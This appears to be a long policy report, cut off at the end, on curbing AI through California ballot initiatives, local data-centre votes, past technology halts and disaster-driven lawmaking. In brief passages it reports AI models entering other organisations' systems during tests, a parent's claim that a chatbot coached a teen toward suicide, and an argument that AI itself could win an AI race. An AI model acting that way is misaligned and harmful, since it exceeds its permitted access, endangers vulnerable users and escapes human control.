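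Those advertisements may matter more to the industry than the seats it lost, because they draw voters' attention to an issue on which most of them disagree with it. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His company and its rivals can spend less on television and more on lobbying, which doesn't give their opponents material for advertisements.

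## Are ballot measures a faster route?

Ballot measures are sometimes faster than legislation, mostly in local disputes over data centres. A statewide initiative in California takes about eleven months at best, roughly as long as an ordinary bill, and nearly three years if its sponsors miss a deadline. Its main advantage is that the governor can't veto it. Local votes can be quicker, and data centres lost 40 of the 41 held on November 3, 2026, but a town can only decide what companies build within its borders.

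### How a California initiative works

Sponsors send the text of a proposed law to the state attorney general, who writes an official title and summary. They then have about six months to collect signatures from registered voters. For 2026, a proposed law needed 546,651 signatures, which is 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and an amendment to the state constitution needed 874,641. If enough signatures are valid, the measure goes to voters at the next November general election, and a simple majority makes it law.

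Few proposed ballot measures become law. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) counts 2,152 proposals since California adopted the process in 1911. Sponsors collected enough signatures for 19% of them, and voters passed 35% of the 401 that reached the ballot. Only about one proposal in fifteen became law, compared with about one in eight of the AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. Rich sponsors have better odds, because most proposals fail for lack of signatures and sponsors can pay people to collect them. In 2020, voters passed Proposition 22 after Uber, Lyft and other gig-work companies spent $200 million on it. The measure freed the companies from giving their drivers full employment benefits.

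Fixed dates leave sponsors little time to qualify a measure. The sponsors of a measure on children and chatbots filed it on January 8, 2026, and it received its title on February 10, according to the Attorney General of California's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026). The state suggested handing in signatures by April 17 so that officials could check a random sample before the June 25 deadline. That left the sponsors 66 days, in which they needed to collect almost 8,300 valid signatures a day. If they had done so and won in November, the law would have taken effect in mid-December, five days after the state certified the results. A proposal filed in March would almost certainly have had to wait for the November 2028 ballot.

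California's legislature takes up new bills every year, while initiatives normally get a vote only every second year. At the midpoint between the best and worst cases, a new idea would take about 23 months to become law by initiative and about 16 by ordinary bill, if the legislature passes it at the first attempt. An initiative is therefore mainly useful when the legislature or the governor would block the idea.

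### Do direct votes bring policy closer to the majority?

Matsusaka's *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* found that state legislators vote against the majority in their district about a third of the time. When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district's opinion, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time. Legislators were no more likely to follow the majority if their district was competitive, if they could run again, or if the media were paying attention.

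This gives some reason to doubt that fear of voters will produce AI laws. It is also in tension with Lax and Phillips's finding that policy matches opinion better on salient issues. But Matsusaka's evidence comes from votes on 33 contested laws, none of which regulated AI developers, and legislators may still respond to voters when they decide which bills to write.

Voters upheld 18 of those 33 laws and repealed the other 15, so direct votes changed policy to match majority opinion in almost half the cases. Citizens had chosen to challenge these laws, so the rate would be much lower for ordinary ones. Comparing states is a better test. Matsusaka did this in an earlier study, *Popular Control of Public Policy* (2010), which covered ten prominent issues in all fifty states. Policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time, and roughly 18 percentage points more often in states that allow initiatives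 than in those that don't. Those states may differ from the rest in other ways, and direct democracy was not among the largest influences that Lax and Phillips found. Initiatives probably help most on issues prominent enough for somebody to organise a petition.

Large majorities in polls can also shrink during a campaign. Matsusaka notes that early polls don't reliably predict the final vote on a measure. Klaus and colleagues add that Californians who are unsure tend to vote no. In their summer 2025 survey of California voters, 46% were concerned about family members using AI for companionship and 43% were not.

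### The fight over children and chatbots

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have made companies meet safety requirements before offering minors companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, then filed a ballot initiative with similar provisions. In December OpenAI filed a rival measure, which according to CalMatters largely repeated a milder law Newsom had just signed. That law required companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind people every three hours that they were talking to an AI.

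Each measure provided that if both passed, only the one with more votes would take effect. If 57% of voters had supported Common Sense's measure and 60% had supported OpenAI's, Common Sense's stricter rules would have failed despite winning a majority. Critics called OpenAI's filing manipulative.

The two sponsors merged their measures in January 2026. The joint version required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages and undergo independent audits, and banned advertising aimed at children. It dropped Common Sense's proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. Other child-safety groups objected to the terms and to the fact that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI alone. In February the sponsors put the measure on hold and took the negotiations to the legislature. In March a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked OpenAI to withdraw the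 measure completely, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue.

On August 31 the legislature passed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents say ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. Newsom signed it ten days later. The law shares much of its content with the joint measure, including age checks and audits, but it also lets families sue over some violations, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The joint measure had relied on the attorney general for enforcement.

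OpenAI kept some influence when the negotiations moved to the legislature. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in tense talks over the bill. OpenAI supported the result, a year after arguing that states should leave AI regulation to Congress.

### Using a vote as a threat

California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative before it officially qualifies for the ballot, so they can offer to drop it in return for a law. Companies that dislike the law may still prefer it to a ballot vote, because they can negotiate its wording and avoid paying for a campaign they might lose. The qualification deadline also forces legislators to decide by a known date.

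California's 2018 privacy law is the best-known example. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, spent about $3 million on an initiative to give people more control over the data companies collect about them, and gathered more than 600,000 signatures. The initiative would have exposed companies to more lawsuits than the eventual law did, and the legislature would have needed a 70% vote to change it. On June 28, the last day Mactaggart could withdraw the initiative, both chambers unanimously passed a compromise bill that had been public for about a week, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it.

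That speed is slightly misleading, because Mactaggart had begun the process in 2017 and companies didn't have to comply until January 2020. They used part of that time to lobby for amendments. Mactaggart returned to the ballot in 2020 with Proposition 24, which strengthened the law and passed with 56% of the vote.

It is harder to tell how much the threat of a vote contributed to Adam's Law. The legislature had already passed AB 1064 once, and the Raine family's lawsuit had drawn attention to the issue. The sponsors also shelved their measure before it qualified, when the threat was still fairly weak. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, told the public broadcaster KQED that sponsors usually start with a very strong proposal and then use it to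 bargain with the legislature. Common Sense had made its concessions to OpenAI before that bargaining began.

### Locking in weak rules

California's legislature can amend an initiative only if the initiative allows it or voters approve the change. The joint measure would have let the legislature amend it, but only by a two-thirds vote. Bennett warned that legislators couldn't return in a year or two to deal with new harms. A company could therefore write mild rules, get voters to approve them, and make it difficult for anyone to tighten them later.

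A two-thirds vote requires 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. Adam's Law would have cleared that easily, with votes of 39 to 0 and 64 to 4. SB 1047, the frontier safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have fallen short, since it received fewer than 50 votes in the Assembly. The requirement would have been a serious obstacle to rules that the largest developers oppose, but not to popular rules on child safety.

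Limits on amending an initiative can also protect strong rules. Proposition 24 lets the legislature amend the privacy law by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose, which makes the law easier to strengthen than to weaken. The danger therefore depends mainly on who writes the amendment clause. Padilla, who co-wrote Adam's Law, also objected to the joint measure in CalMatters on the grounds that legislative hearings let the public comment on a law before it passes. Voters can only accept or reject an initiative as written.

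### A measure on AI development itself

Another California proposal would have directly regulated AI development. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* describes a seven-member state commission that would have licensed large AI companies. The companies would have had to submit plans covering job losses, safety and loss of human control, and notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities. If a plan was inadequate, the commission could have limited the expansion.

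Alexander Oldham filed the measure on December 1, 2025. The state cleared it for signatures on February 5, and it was withdrawn three weeks later. Two other proposals, aimed at OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit, would have created a commission able to shut down AI models. An initiative could therefore act on frontier AI much more directly than any local vote, but it would need hundreds of thousands of signatures and would probably face a very expensive opposing campaign.

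### The local votes of November 2026

The 41 local measures on data centres were spread across ten states, and 21 were in Ohio. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) divides them by type.

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Passed |
| Partial bans, such as bans on large data centres only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Passed |
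| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Advisory questions opposing data centres | 2 | Passed |
| Advisory questions supporting data centres | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning, permission or terms for particular sites | 6 | Rejected |
| Extra review of industrial projects, including data centres | 1 | Rejected |

The last row shows the industry's only win, in Harwood, North Dakota. Nine of its 40 defeats were advisory votes, which are not binding. The three moratoriums, all in Maine, expire after six months unless the towns extend them. The full and partial bans are the strongest results, though many of the partial bans apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power.

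These towns were not a random sample, since opponents were most likely to organise where they expected to win. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that by September, citizens' petitions had put 31 of the 38 measures then scheduled on the ballot, and local governments the other seven. Still, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across the measures opposed data centres, and national polls also lean against them.

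The local route was quick in some places. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents who wanted to overturn the rezoning of land for a $6 billion data centre needed 1,122 valid signatures. They submitted their petition on March 20, and in November about 80% of voters rejected the rezoning. A petition can also have an effect before anyone votes. When residents of Mason, Michigan, challenged a data centre ordinance they considered too weak, the city council repealed it. The mayor explained that waiting for a vote would have suspended the ordinance and kept the council from acting for five months.

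Officials and courts can also keep a question off the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that voters could not challenge tax incentives for a data centre. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.

Statewide attempts took longer. Ohio's attorney general cleared a constitutional amendment banning data centres above 25 megawatts on March 26, which left its supporters 14 weeks to collect 413,487 signatures. They missed the July 1 deadline and are now aiming for November 2027. A Massachusetts proposal to require a two-thirds vote for local data centre permits could reach the ballot in November 2028 at the earliest.

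### What a data centre vote controls

A local ban limits where companies can build computing capacity. It has no direct effect on how they train a model or what people use it for, and it applies equally to developers that test their models carefully and those that don't. None of these measures lets a town allow a data centre on condition that a safety test goes well.

Some votes may not stop the project that prompted them. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters approved a ban they hoped would keep out an 18-building Amazon campus. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, the ban probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby. She also reports that voters in Ashville chose to block a campus that was under construction. But Bonatesta writes that they rejected a document guiding the village's negotiations with the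 developer, so it isn't clear that construction has to stop.

Companies can also work around local opposition. Microsoft dropped a proposed data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, but said it would look for another site in the area. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing land for a large project called Project Blue. The developer redesigned the project to use less water and continued on the same land, outside the city limits. Local opposition can therefore fail to reduce construction, though these two cases don't show how often it does. Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition, counted $98 billion of US projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, but that total doesn't measure how much capacity companies later built elsewhere.

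Developers will find it harder to move data centres elsewhere if whole states refuse them. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. Texas alone matters more than many towns combined. Its outgoing governor ordered a halt to data centre permits in September, and Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him, campaigned on a moratorium. One Texas site under construction, meant mostly to serve Anthropic, would have 6,400 megawatts of capacity, more than four times the maximum of Meta's planned data centre in Piqua, Ohio. Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also want statewide pauses. If several large states stopped construction at once, developers might have to train models more slowly or build abroad.

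Local votes can push state politicians in that direction. Piqua's voters banned data centres and also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta's project, removing them before their terms ended. Other local officials can now see that they could lose office for backing a data centre.

States can also override towns. In 2025 West Virginia passed a law that prevents counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules to certain large data centres, so a local ban there would not affect those projects. Federal preemption is a smaller threat to the subjects that voters took up in 2026. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws asked for federal legislation that would still leave child safety, and most decisions about data centre sites, to the states. It made no such exception for rules on how companies develop frontier models. If Congress blocked those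 rules, a voter-approved law like the one proposed for California's safety commission would be just as vulnerable as an ordinary statute.

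## When has public opposition stopped a technology?

Public opposition has stopped several technologies, most quickly when few people depended on them yet. Austrians voted against opening a finished nuclear plant in 1978, about two years after its opponents organised nationally. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, 48 years after protesters first occupied a building site. AI has some of the features that made these halts possible, such as having few leading developers. But a huge number of people already use it, and companies in most countries can build a more capable model without anyone's permission.

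### A finished reactor that never opened

Austria's parliament unanimously backed a nuclear power plant in the 1960s, and construction began in April 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. The plant would have supplied about 10% of the country's electricity, and the government planned two more. In 1976 the government began a campaign to promote nuclear power, but it started an argument instead. Opponents formed a national alliance that included both left-wing activists and conservatives worried about their families, and large demonstrations followed in 1977.

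Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, called a referendum he expected to win and hinted he might resign if he lost. On November 5, 1978, 50.47% voted against opening the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, which compares anti-nuclear movements in 18 countries, calls the result "sort of an accident". Kolb thinks the movement would very likely have lost if most leaders of the conservative opposition had not argued for a No vote. Some conservatives presumably voted against Kreisky as much as against the reactor.

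Parliament banned nuclear power within six weeks. Kreisky stayed in office and won a larger majority the next year. The plant had cost about €1.4 billion in today's money and has never produced electricity. Utilities built a coal and gas plant nearby, and Austria still imports some power from neighbours that have reactors. A few politicians tried to lift the ban, but most efforts ended after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

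### Germany's long exit

West Germany's movement was much larger, and it took far longer to succeed. In February 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border. Police cleared the site, but several thousand people reoccupied it a few days later. The occupation lasted most of the year and ended when the state government and the contractor agreed to a moratorium. The utility never built the plant.

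Opponents also went to court. In 1977 judges suspended work on several German nuclear plants, partly because politicians no longer agreed on whether the country needed them. Kolb found that lawsuits permanently stopped only one plant, but the delays made the others more expensive. He cites an estimate that nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without the delays from court orders and changing safety rules.

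In Germany, closing reactors that were already running required a change of government. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, report that the Social Democrats resolved in 1986 to phase out nuclear power within ten years. But the party was in opposition and did not return to national office until 1998, in coalition with the Greens, a party with roots in the anti-nuclear movement. Kirchhof (2020), in *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, dates the phase-out decision to that year. The coalition then had to negotiate with the utilities. Its law, which took effect in 2002, banned new plants and limited existing ones to a total operating life of about 32 years.

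In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years. It reversed itself a few months later, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, closing eight of the 17 reactors almost at once and setting 2022 as the deadline for the rest. The 2002 phase-out law had come about because voters replaced the government, whereas in 2011 a sitting government changed its own policy in response to public opinion.

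The last three reactors closed on April 15, 2023, a few months late because Germany had lost its supply of Russian gas. The government was carrying out a phase-out that the public had wanted in 2011, but opinion had since changed again. In a poll that month for the broadcaster ARD, 59% of Germans thought the closure was wrong.

### The American supersonic airliner

In the 1960s the US government agreed to pay 75% of the cost of developing a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966. Supersonic aircraft produce a loud boom that people hear all along the flight path. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had tested public reaction in 1964 by producing 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City. It reported that most residents felt they could learn to live with the booms, but it stopped the tests early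 after complaints of damage.

William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 to oppose the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner Boeing was developing with federal funding. Environmental groups joined the campaign, and some scientists warned that the aircraft would harm the ozone layer. In March 1971, the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end the funding, as the House had already done. Boeing cancelled the SST without finishing a prototype.

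The opponents only had to persuade Congress to stop paying for the SST, not to ban it. Boeing could legally have continued with its own money, and the fact that it didn't suggests that the aircraft was a poor investment. Airlines had doubted from the start that they could run it at a profit. Public opposition probably ended a project that would have struggled anyway.

In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land. Britain and France finished their supersonic airliner, Concorde, but only their national airlines bought it, and the manufacturers built just 20. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Concorde last flew in 2003. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the ban, and an American company, Boom, hopes to start supersonic service around 2029.

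### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union set up a procedure for approving genetically modified (GM) crops in 1990 and had approved 18 varieties by 1998, according to Reuters' *Chronology of EU's ban on gene crops and foods* (2004). Organised protest grew in 1996, when large shipments of American GM soybeans reached European ports. Britain had just admitted that mad cow disease could probably infect people, which left many Europeans unwilling to trust officials about food.

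Austria banned an approved variety of genetically modified (GM) maize in February 1997, and over the next three years it and five other countries banned more approved GM crops, according to *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules-Based System*, an article from Global Farmer Network, which supports these crops. Protests also led large food retailers to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products, as Murphy and Levidow describe. The EU stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998, about two years after the protests grew. In 1999 ministers made clear that approvals would not resume until new laws had restored public confidence.

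The EU never passed a ban on new genetically modified crops. Each one needed EU approval, so the EU could keep it out by not deciding. American regulators kept approving new crops that exporters could not sell in Europe, at a cost that US industry groups put at $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de facto GM moratorium*. In May 2003 the United States took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO panel found that there had been a general moratorium in practice, according to the legal database InforMEA. The panel also ruled against national bans in six countries, a decision that Greens/EFA's *No GMOs in our fields or on our tables* condemned as a gift to seed companies.

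The EU started approving GM crops again in May 2004, but European farmers still grow very few of them. In June 2005 ministers refused to lift some of the national bans, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology. Emily Smith reported around the time of the WTO ruling that 58% of Europeans thought GM food should not be encouraged. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban GM crops from their fields without showing that the crops are dangerous, and more than half did so within the year. But European livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soya, so GM farming largely continued outside Europe. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for many gene-edited plants.

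### Why similar protests failed in France

France built more than 50 reactors despite a strong anti-nuclear movement. Kolb gives the French and German movements the same score for strength, the highest on his scale. In July 1977 at least 40,000 people protested at the site of an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville, and one of them died in clashes with the police. Between 1975 and 1981 opponents sued over more than fourteen planned plants, and the courts dismissed or rejected nearly all of the cases. In 1981 the new president, François Mitterrand, cancelled a plant in Brittany that local people had fought for years, but he kept most of the programme.

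Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared France with Sweden, the United States and West Germany, and attributed the different outcomes to political institutions. He considered how easily outsiders could influence a government's decisions and how well the government could carry them out.

| Country | Open to outsiders? | Able to carry out its policy? | Nuclear programme by the mid-1980s |
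|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Limited to 12 reactors, with a promise to close them by 2010 |
| United States | Yes | Weakly | Long delays and many cancellations |
| West Germany | Hardly | Weakly | Long delays |
| France | Hardly | Yes | Built largely as planned |

The French government could order reactors from the state-owned utility EDF without asking parliament for a law. France had no atomic energy statute that set safety principles, so opponents could sue over little except faulty procedure. American and West German opponents could rarely change national policy either, but they could delay individual plants. Kitschelt notes that no appeals court in either country had permanently revoked a plant's licence. Instead, the delays raised costs, and utilities cancelled plants as electricity demand grew more slowly than they had forecast.

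Kitschelt points out that West Germany and Sweden both retreated although their energy industries were also fairly weak, which counts against the view that the French programme went ahead because a weak industry needed firm government support. French opinion was also slightly more favourable. In a poll after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, 45% wanted to continue the programme and 37% opposed it, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. More than 75% thought a similar accident could happen in France and that nobody would tell them the truth about it.

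Public opinion on nuclear power may partly have followed policy. Koopmans and Duyvendak found that anti-nuclear movements gained more public support where they had managed to block or slow nuclear plants. After Chernobyl, people demonstrated in the German city of Saarbrücken against a reactor across the border at Cattenom, while the French did not challenge it. People may put little effort into an issue when they see no chance of winning.

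Kolb tested Kitschelt's explanation by calculating what share of its intended reactors each of 18 countries had given up before Chernobyl. The correlation between this share and open institutions was only 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The correlation was 0.63 for division among political leaders, 0.57 for public opinion, and 0.34 for the strength of the anti-nuclear movement, though the last figure could be due to chance. The correlation for open institutions rose to 0.51 when Kolb left out Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where the movement was trying to prevent a first plant. Movements in those four countries did far better than most, which Kolb attributes to their governments having spent little on nuclear power and so having less to lose by giving it up.

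Eighteen countries are too few to separate these causes, since leaders tend to disagree where the public is hostile. But when politicians were united against a protest movement, its size predicted strikingly little.

### What the cases have in common

| | Zwentendorf | German reactors | US SST | GM crops in the EU | French reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from organised opposition to halt | About 2 years | 27 years to the law, 48 to the last closure | 4 years | About 2 years | No halt |
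| Visible sites | One plant | Many plants | No fixed site, but audible booms | Fields and supermarket shelves | Many plants |
| Substitutes | Hydropower, coal, gas, imports | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Ordinary jets | Ordinary crops | Mostly imported fuel |
| Installed base | One unopened plant | 19 reactors in 2002 | None | Few crops in the fields | Small in 1974, later more than 50 reactors |
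| Owners | One joint venture | Four main utilities | One manufacturer | A few seed companies, many farmers | One state utility |
| Public funding | Publicly owned utilities | Mainly for research | 75% of development | Little | State-owned utility |
| Moved abroad? | Partly, through imported power | Partly, through imported power | Concorde and the Tu-144 continued, with little success | Yes, mainly to the Americas | – |

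The size of the installed base best matches how long each halt took. The three quick halts came before many people were using the technology. The SST's few owners and heavy public funding made it easy to stop, but the same features helped France build its reactors, because the government that controlled the money wanted them. Substitutes surely make a halt less painful, although Kolb found no clear link between a country's dependence on imported energy and the fate of its nuclear programme.

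The table leaves out who needed permission. Congress had to keep funding the SST, and European governments had to approve each new crop. If politicians disagreed or did nothing, these technologies stopped. In Germany, operating reactors already had their licences, so opponents needed a majority to pass a law closing them.

### How AI compares

Data centres are as visible as power stations, and opponents have blocked many of them. But unlike a nuclear plant, which has one purpose, a data centre may be training a dangerous model or storing holiday photos, and the neighbours can't tell which. AI is also harder for consumers to refuse than GM food. European retailers dropped GM ingredients because they feared shoppers wouldn't buy them, but people often don't know when a bank or an employer is using AI to make decisions about them.

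The available substitutes depend on what opponents want to stop. If a government banned AI altogether, many firms would have to hire people again or leave the work undone. If it banned only models more capable than today's, firms could keep using their current models, as airlines kept their ordinary jets when Congress cancelled the SST.

The installed base also depends on the target. Companies, schools and governments already use AI every day, so withdrawing it would be more like closing Germany's reactors. An unbuilt model has no users to defend it. If Kolb's finding applies to AI, which is an inference, opponents would do better to try to prevent the next generation than to remove the current one. But they wouldn't have long, because customers start to depend on a new model within months of its release. Developers also build data centres for future models years ahead, so they will have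 spent a great deal on a model before anyone can object to it.

A handful of companies develop the most capable models, and most of the advanced chips they need come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. In this respect, AI resembles the SST more than GM farming. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download. No government could then find and delete every copy, so a halt could stop only new models of this kind.

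Private investors pay for most AI development, so Congress can't end it by refusing money, the way it ended the SST. American developers also don't need a licence to train or release a model. Opponents therefore need Congress to pass a law, while developers can carry on if it does nothing. A licensing law would reverse this, because a developer would have to wait whenever officials couldn't agree. The withdrawn California proposal for an AI safety commission was an attempt at such a law. Data centre projects that need rezoning already have to wait for officials to agree, which may help explain why local opponents have done so well.

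AI can also move abroad more easily than a power station. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it almost everywhere, so a national ban on training wouldn't protect people from a model trained elsewhere. Europe could check maize shipments at its ports. Governments can also block a foreign AI service, as Italy briefly did with ChatGPT, but this is harder when people can download the model and run it themselves.

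Stopping the use of existing AI systems would therefore probably take at least as long as Germany's nuclear exit. Preventing a new generation of models looks more feasible, but opponents would still have to get a law passed, and the law would be of limited use if other countries kept developing them.

### Do these precedents apply to AI?

Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and thinks people dismiss the idea of slowing AI too quickly. Her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* lists technologies that societies had slowed or avoided despite their apparent value, including human cloning and some kinds of vaccine research. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects such cases in more detail. It looks for people or organisations that could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm it might do to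 others. The project aims to find out when such concerns can overcome large incentives.

Others think AI is too valuable for these precedents to apply. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argued in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025) that societies don't hold back technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they stand to gain if they are right. Rogers (2025), in *Emphasizing Deliberation and Critical Thinking in an AI Hype World*, also doubts that bans on technology work, but favours slower and more deliberate use.

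Countries that halted these technologies lost far less than they might lose by giving up AI. The SST would probably have lost money, European farmers could grow ordinary maize, and Germany could burn coal instead of using nuclear power. The precedents are more useful for narrower aims, such as delaying the most capable models for a few years, because a country would give up much less.

Opponents have often singled out one use of a general technology, which weakens the objection that AI is part of too many products to be stopped. Europe stopped approving GM crops while its hospitals went on using insulin from genetically modified bacteria, and Congress cancelled a supersonic jet without restricting aviation in general. A law could similarly single out the largest AI training runs. That line would be harder to draw than the one between supersonic and ordinary jets, because developers keep finding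 ways to make smaller models do what only large ones could do before.

International competition is the hardest objection to answer. Supporters of the SST also warned that America would fall behind Europe and the Soviet Union. They were wrong, since Concorde sold badly and American companies kept dominating the airliner market. But an airline could safely wait to see whether Concorde made money, and a government that thinks a rival's AI could break into its military networks may not be willing to wait. None of the four halts required an agreement between rival powers, but a lasting halt to frontier AI probably would.

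Grace argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023) that AI differs from an ordinary arms race, in which one side can pull ahead and win, because the winner of a race to advanced AI may be the AI itself. If she is right, a government would have a selfish reason to slow down even if its rivals kept going. But a government that thinks it can control its own systems will still want to build advanced AI first, so the argument depends on persuading governments that the danger is real.

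Any list of halted technologies also makes opposition look more successful than it is, because people remember the halts better than the failed campaigns. Thomas Dekeyser's book *Techno-Negative*, which GEO's *Why refusing AI is a fight for the soul* describes, goes back to medieval monks who banned tools and 17th-century weavers who burned looms, though the looms spread anyway. Researchers have the same bias. Kolb complains that studies of protest mostly choose strong or successful movements, and Kirchhof's book covers five countries that had all decided to give up nuclear power, leaving out France and Britain. Sweden, one of the five, voted in a 1980 referendum to phase out nuclear power slowly, but it still runs six reactors and now wants to build more.

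The record is also somewhat biased in the other direction, because a company that quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves little for historians to find. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, so its collection can show that restraint is possible but not how often it happens. Kolb's 18 countries are a fairer sample because he included the failures. By his scoring, the anti-nuclear movement failed in five countries, had some success in seven and was highly successful in six. That is a higher success rate than sceptics might expect, but it comes from a single technology, and people could get electricity in other ways.

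## Would an AI disaster open the way to sudden change?

An AI disaster could lead to sudden change, but many disasters in other fields have changed very little. In 1962 Congress passed a strict drug law 87 days after Americans read about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects abroad. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun buyers, yet Congress passed no major gun control law until 2022. In a milder case in 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Public concern rose and legislators introduced bills, but Congress had passed none of them by the end of November.

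### What a disaster can and can't supply

The political scientist John Kingdon spent the late 1970s interviewing officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on health and transport. He wanted to know why Congress ignores a subject for years and then suddenly acts. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three things must be true at the same time. Officials must see a situation as a problem, specialists must have a workable proposal, and political conditions must be favourable, which depends on the public mood, organised interests and who holds office. This opens a policy window, a short period in which a large policy change is politically possible.

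A disaster can draw attention to a problem and change the public mood, but somebody still has to write the bill, and specialists usually need years to work out a proposal that enough people can accept. Kingdon found that advocates often start with a favourite solution and wait for a problem to attach it to, so the law that follows a disaster may have been written for something else.

In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs explained why public attention to a problem fades. At first only experts worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the country can solve the problem. Enthusiasm drops when people realise what they would have to give up to solve it, especially if many of them benefit from the current arrangements. They get bored or discouraged, and their attention moves to another issue. Downs added that agencies set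 up while attention was high usually outlast it.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to see which disasters get onto the political agenda. A disaster was more likely to become a focusing event, one that draws public and political attention to a problem, if an organised group was ready to use it. After large earthquakes, seismologists and engineers pressed Congress for research and safer buildings. There was no comparable group of experts for hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

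The harm also had to be visible and hard to dispute. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 produced pictures of oil-covered birds, and one company was to blame. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills, but settled the matter within 17 months of this one. Nuclear accidents were more ambiguous, because radiation is invisible and each side could claim an accident as evidence for its own view.

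### Thalidomide

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of its prices. His 1961 bill would have made companies prove that their drugs worked and license their patents to competitors after three years. By June 1962 the industry's allies in the Senate had removed much of the bill, with the Kennedy administration's agreement.

On July 15 *The Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly rejecting the company's safety evidence. The drug injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Its German maker had withdrawn it the previous November, but few Americans had noticed. The Senate passed a stronger version of Kefauver's bill 78 to 0 in August, and President Kennedy signed the final law on October 10.

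The law required the FDA to approve each new drug before companies could sell it. Previously, a company could start selling a drug if the agency failed to object in time. But Congress left out the patent provisions, which the industry particularly disliked. The law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Congress had used a safety scandal to pass part of a bill about prices and effectiveness. The FDA then had to review thousands of older drugs and was still finishing that work in the 1980s.

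### Three Mile Island

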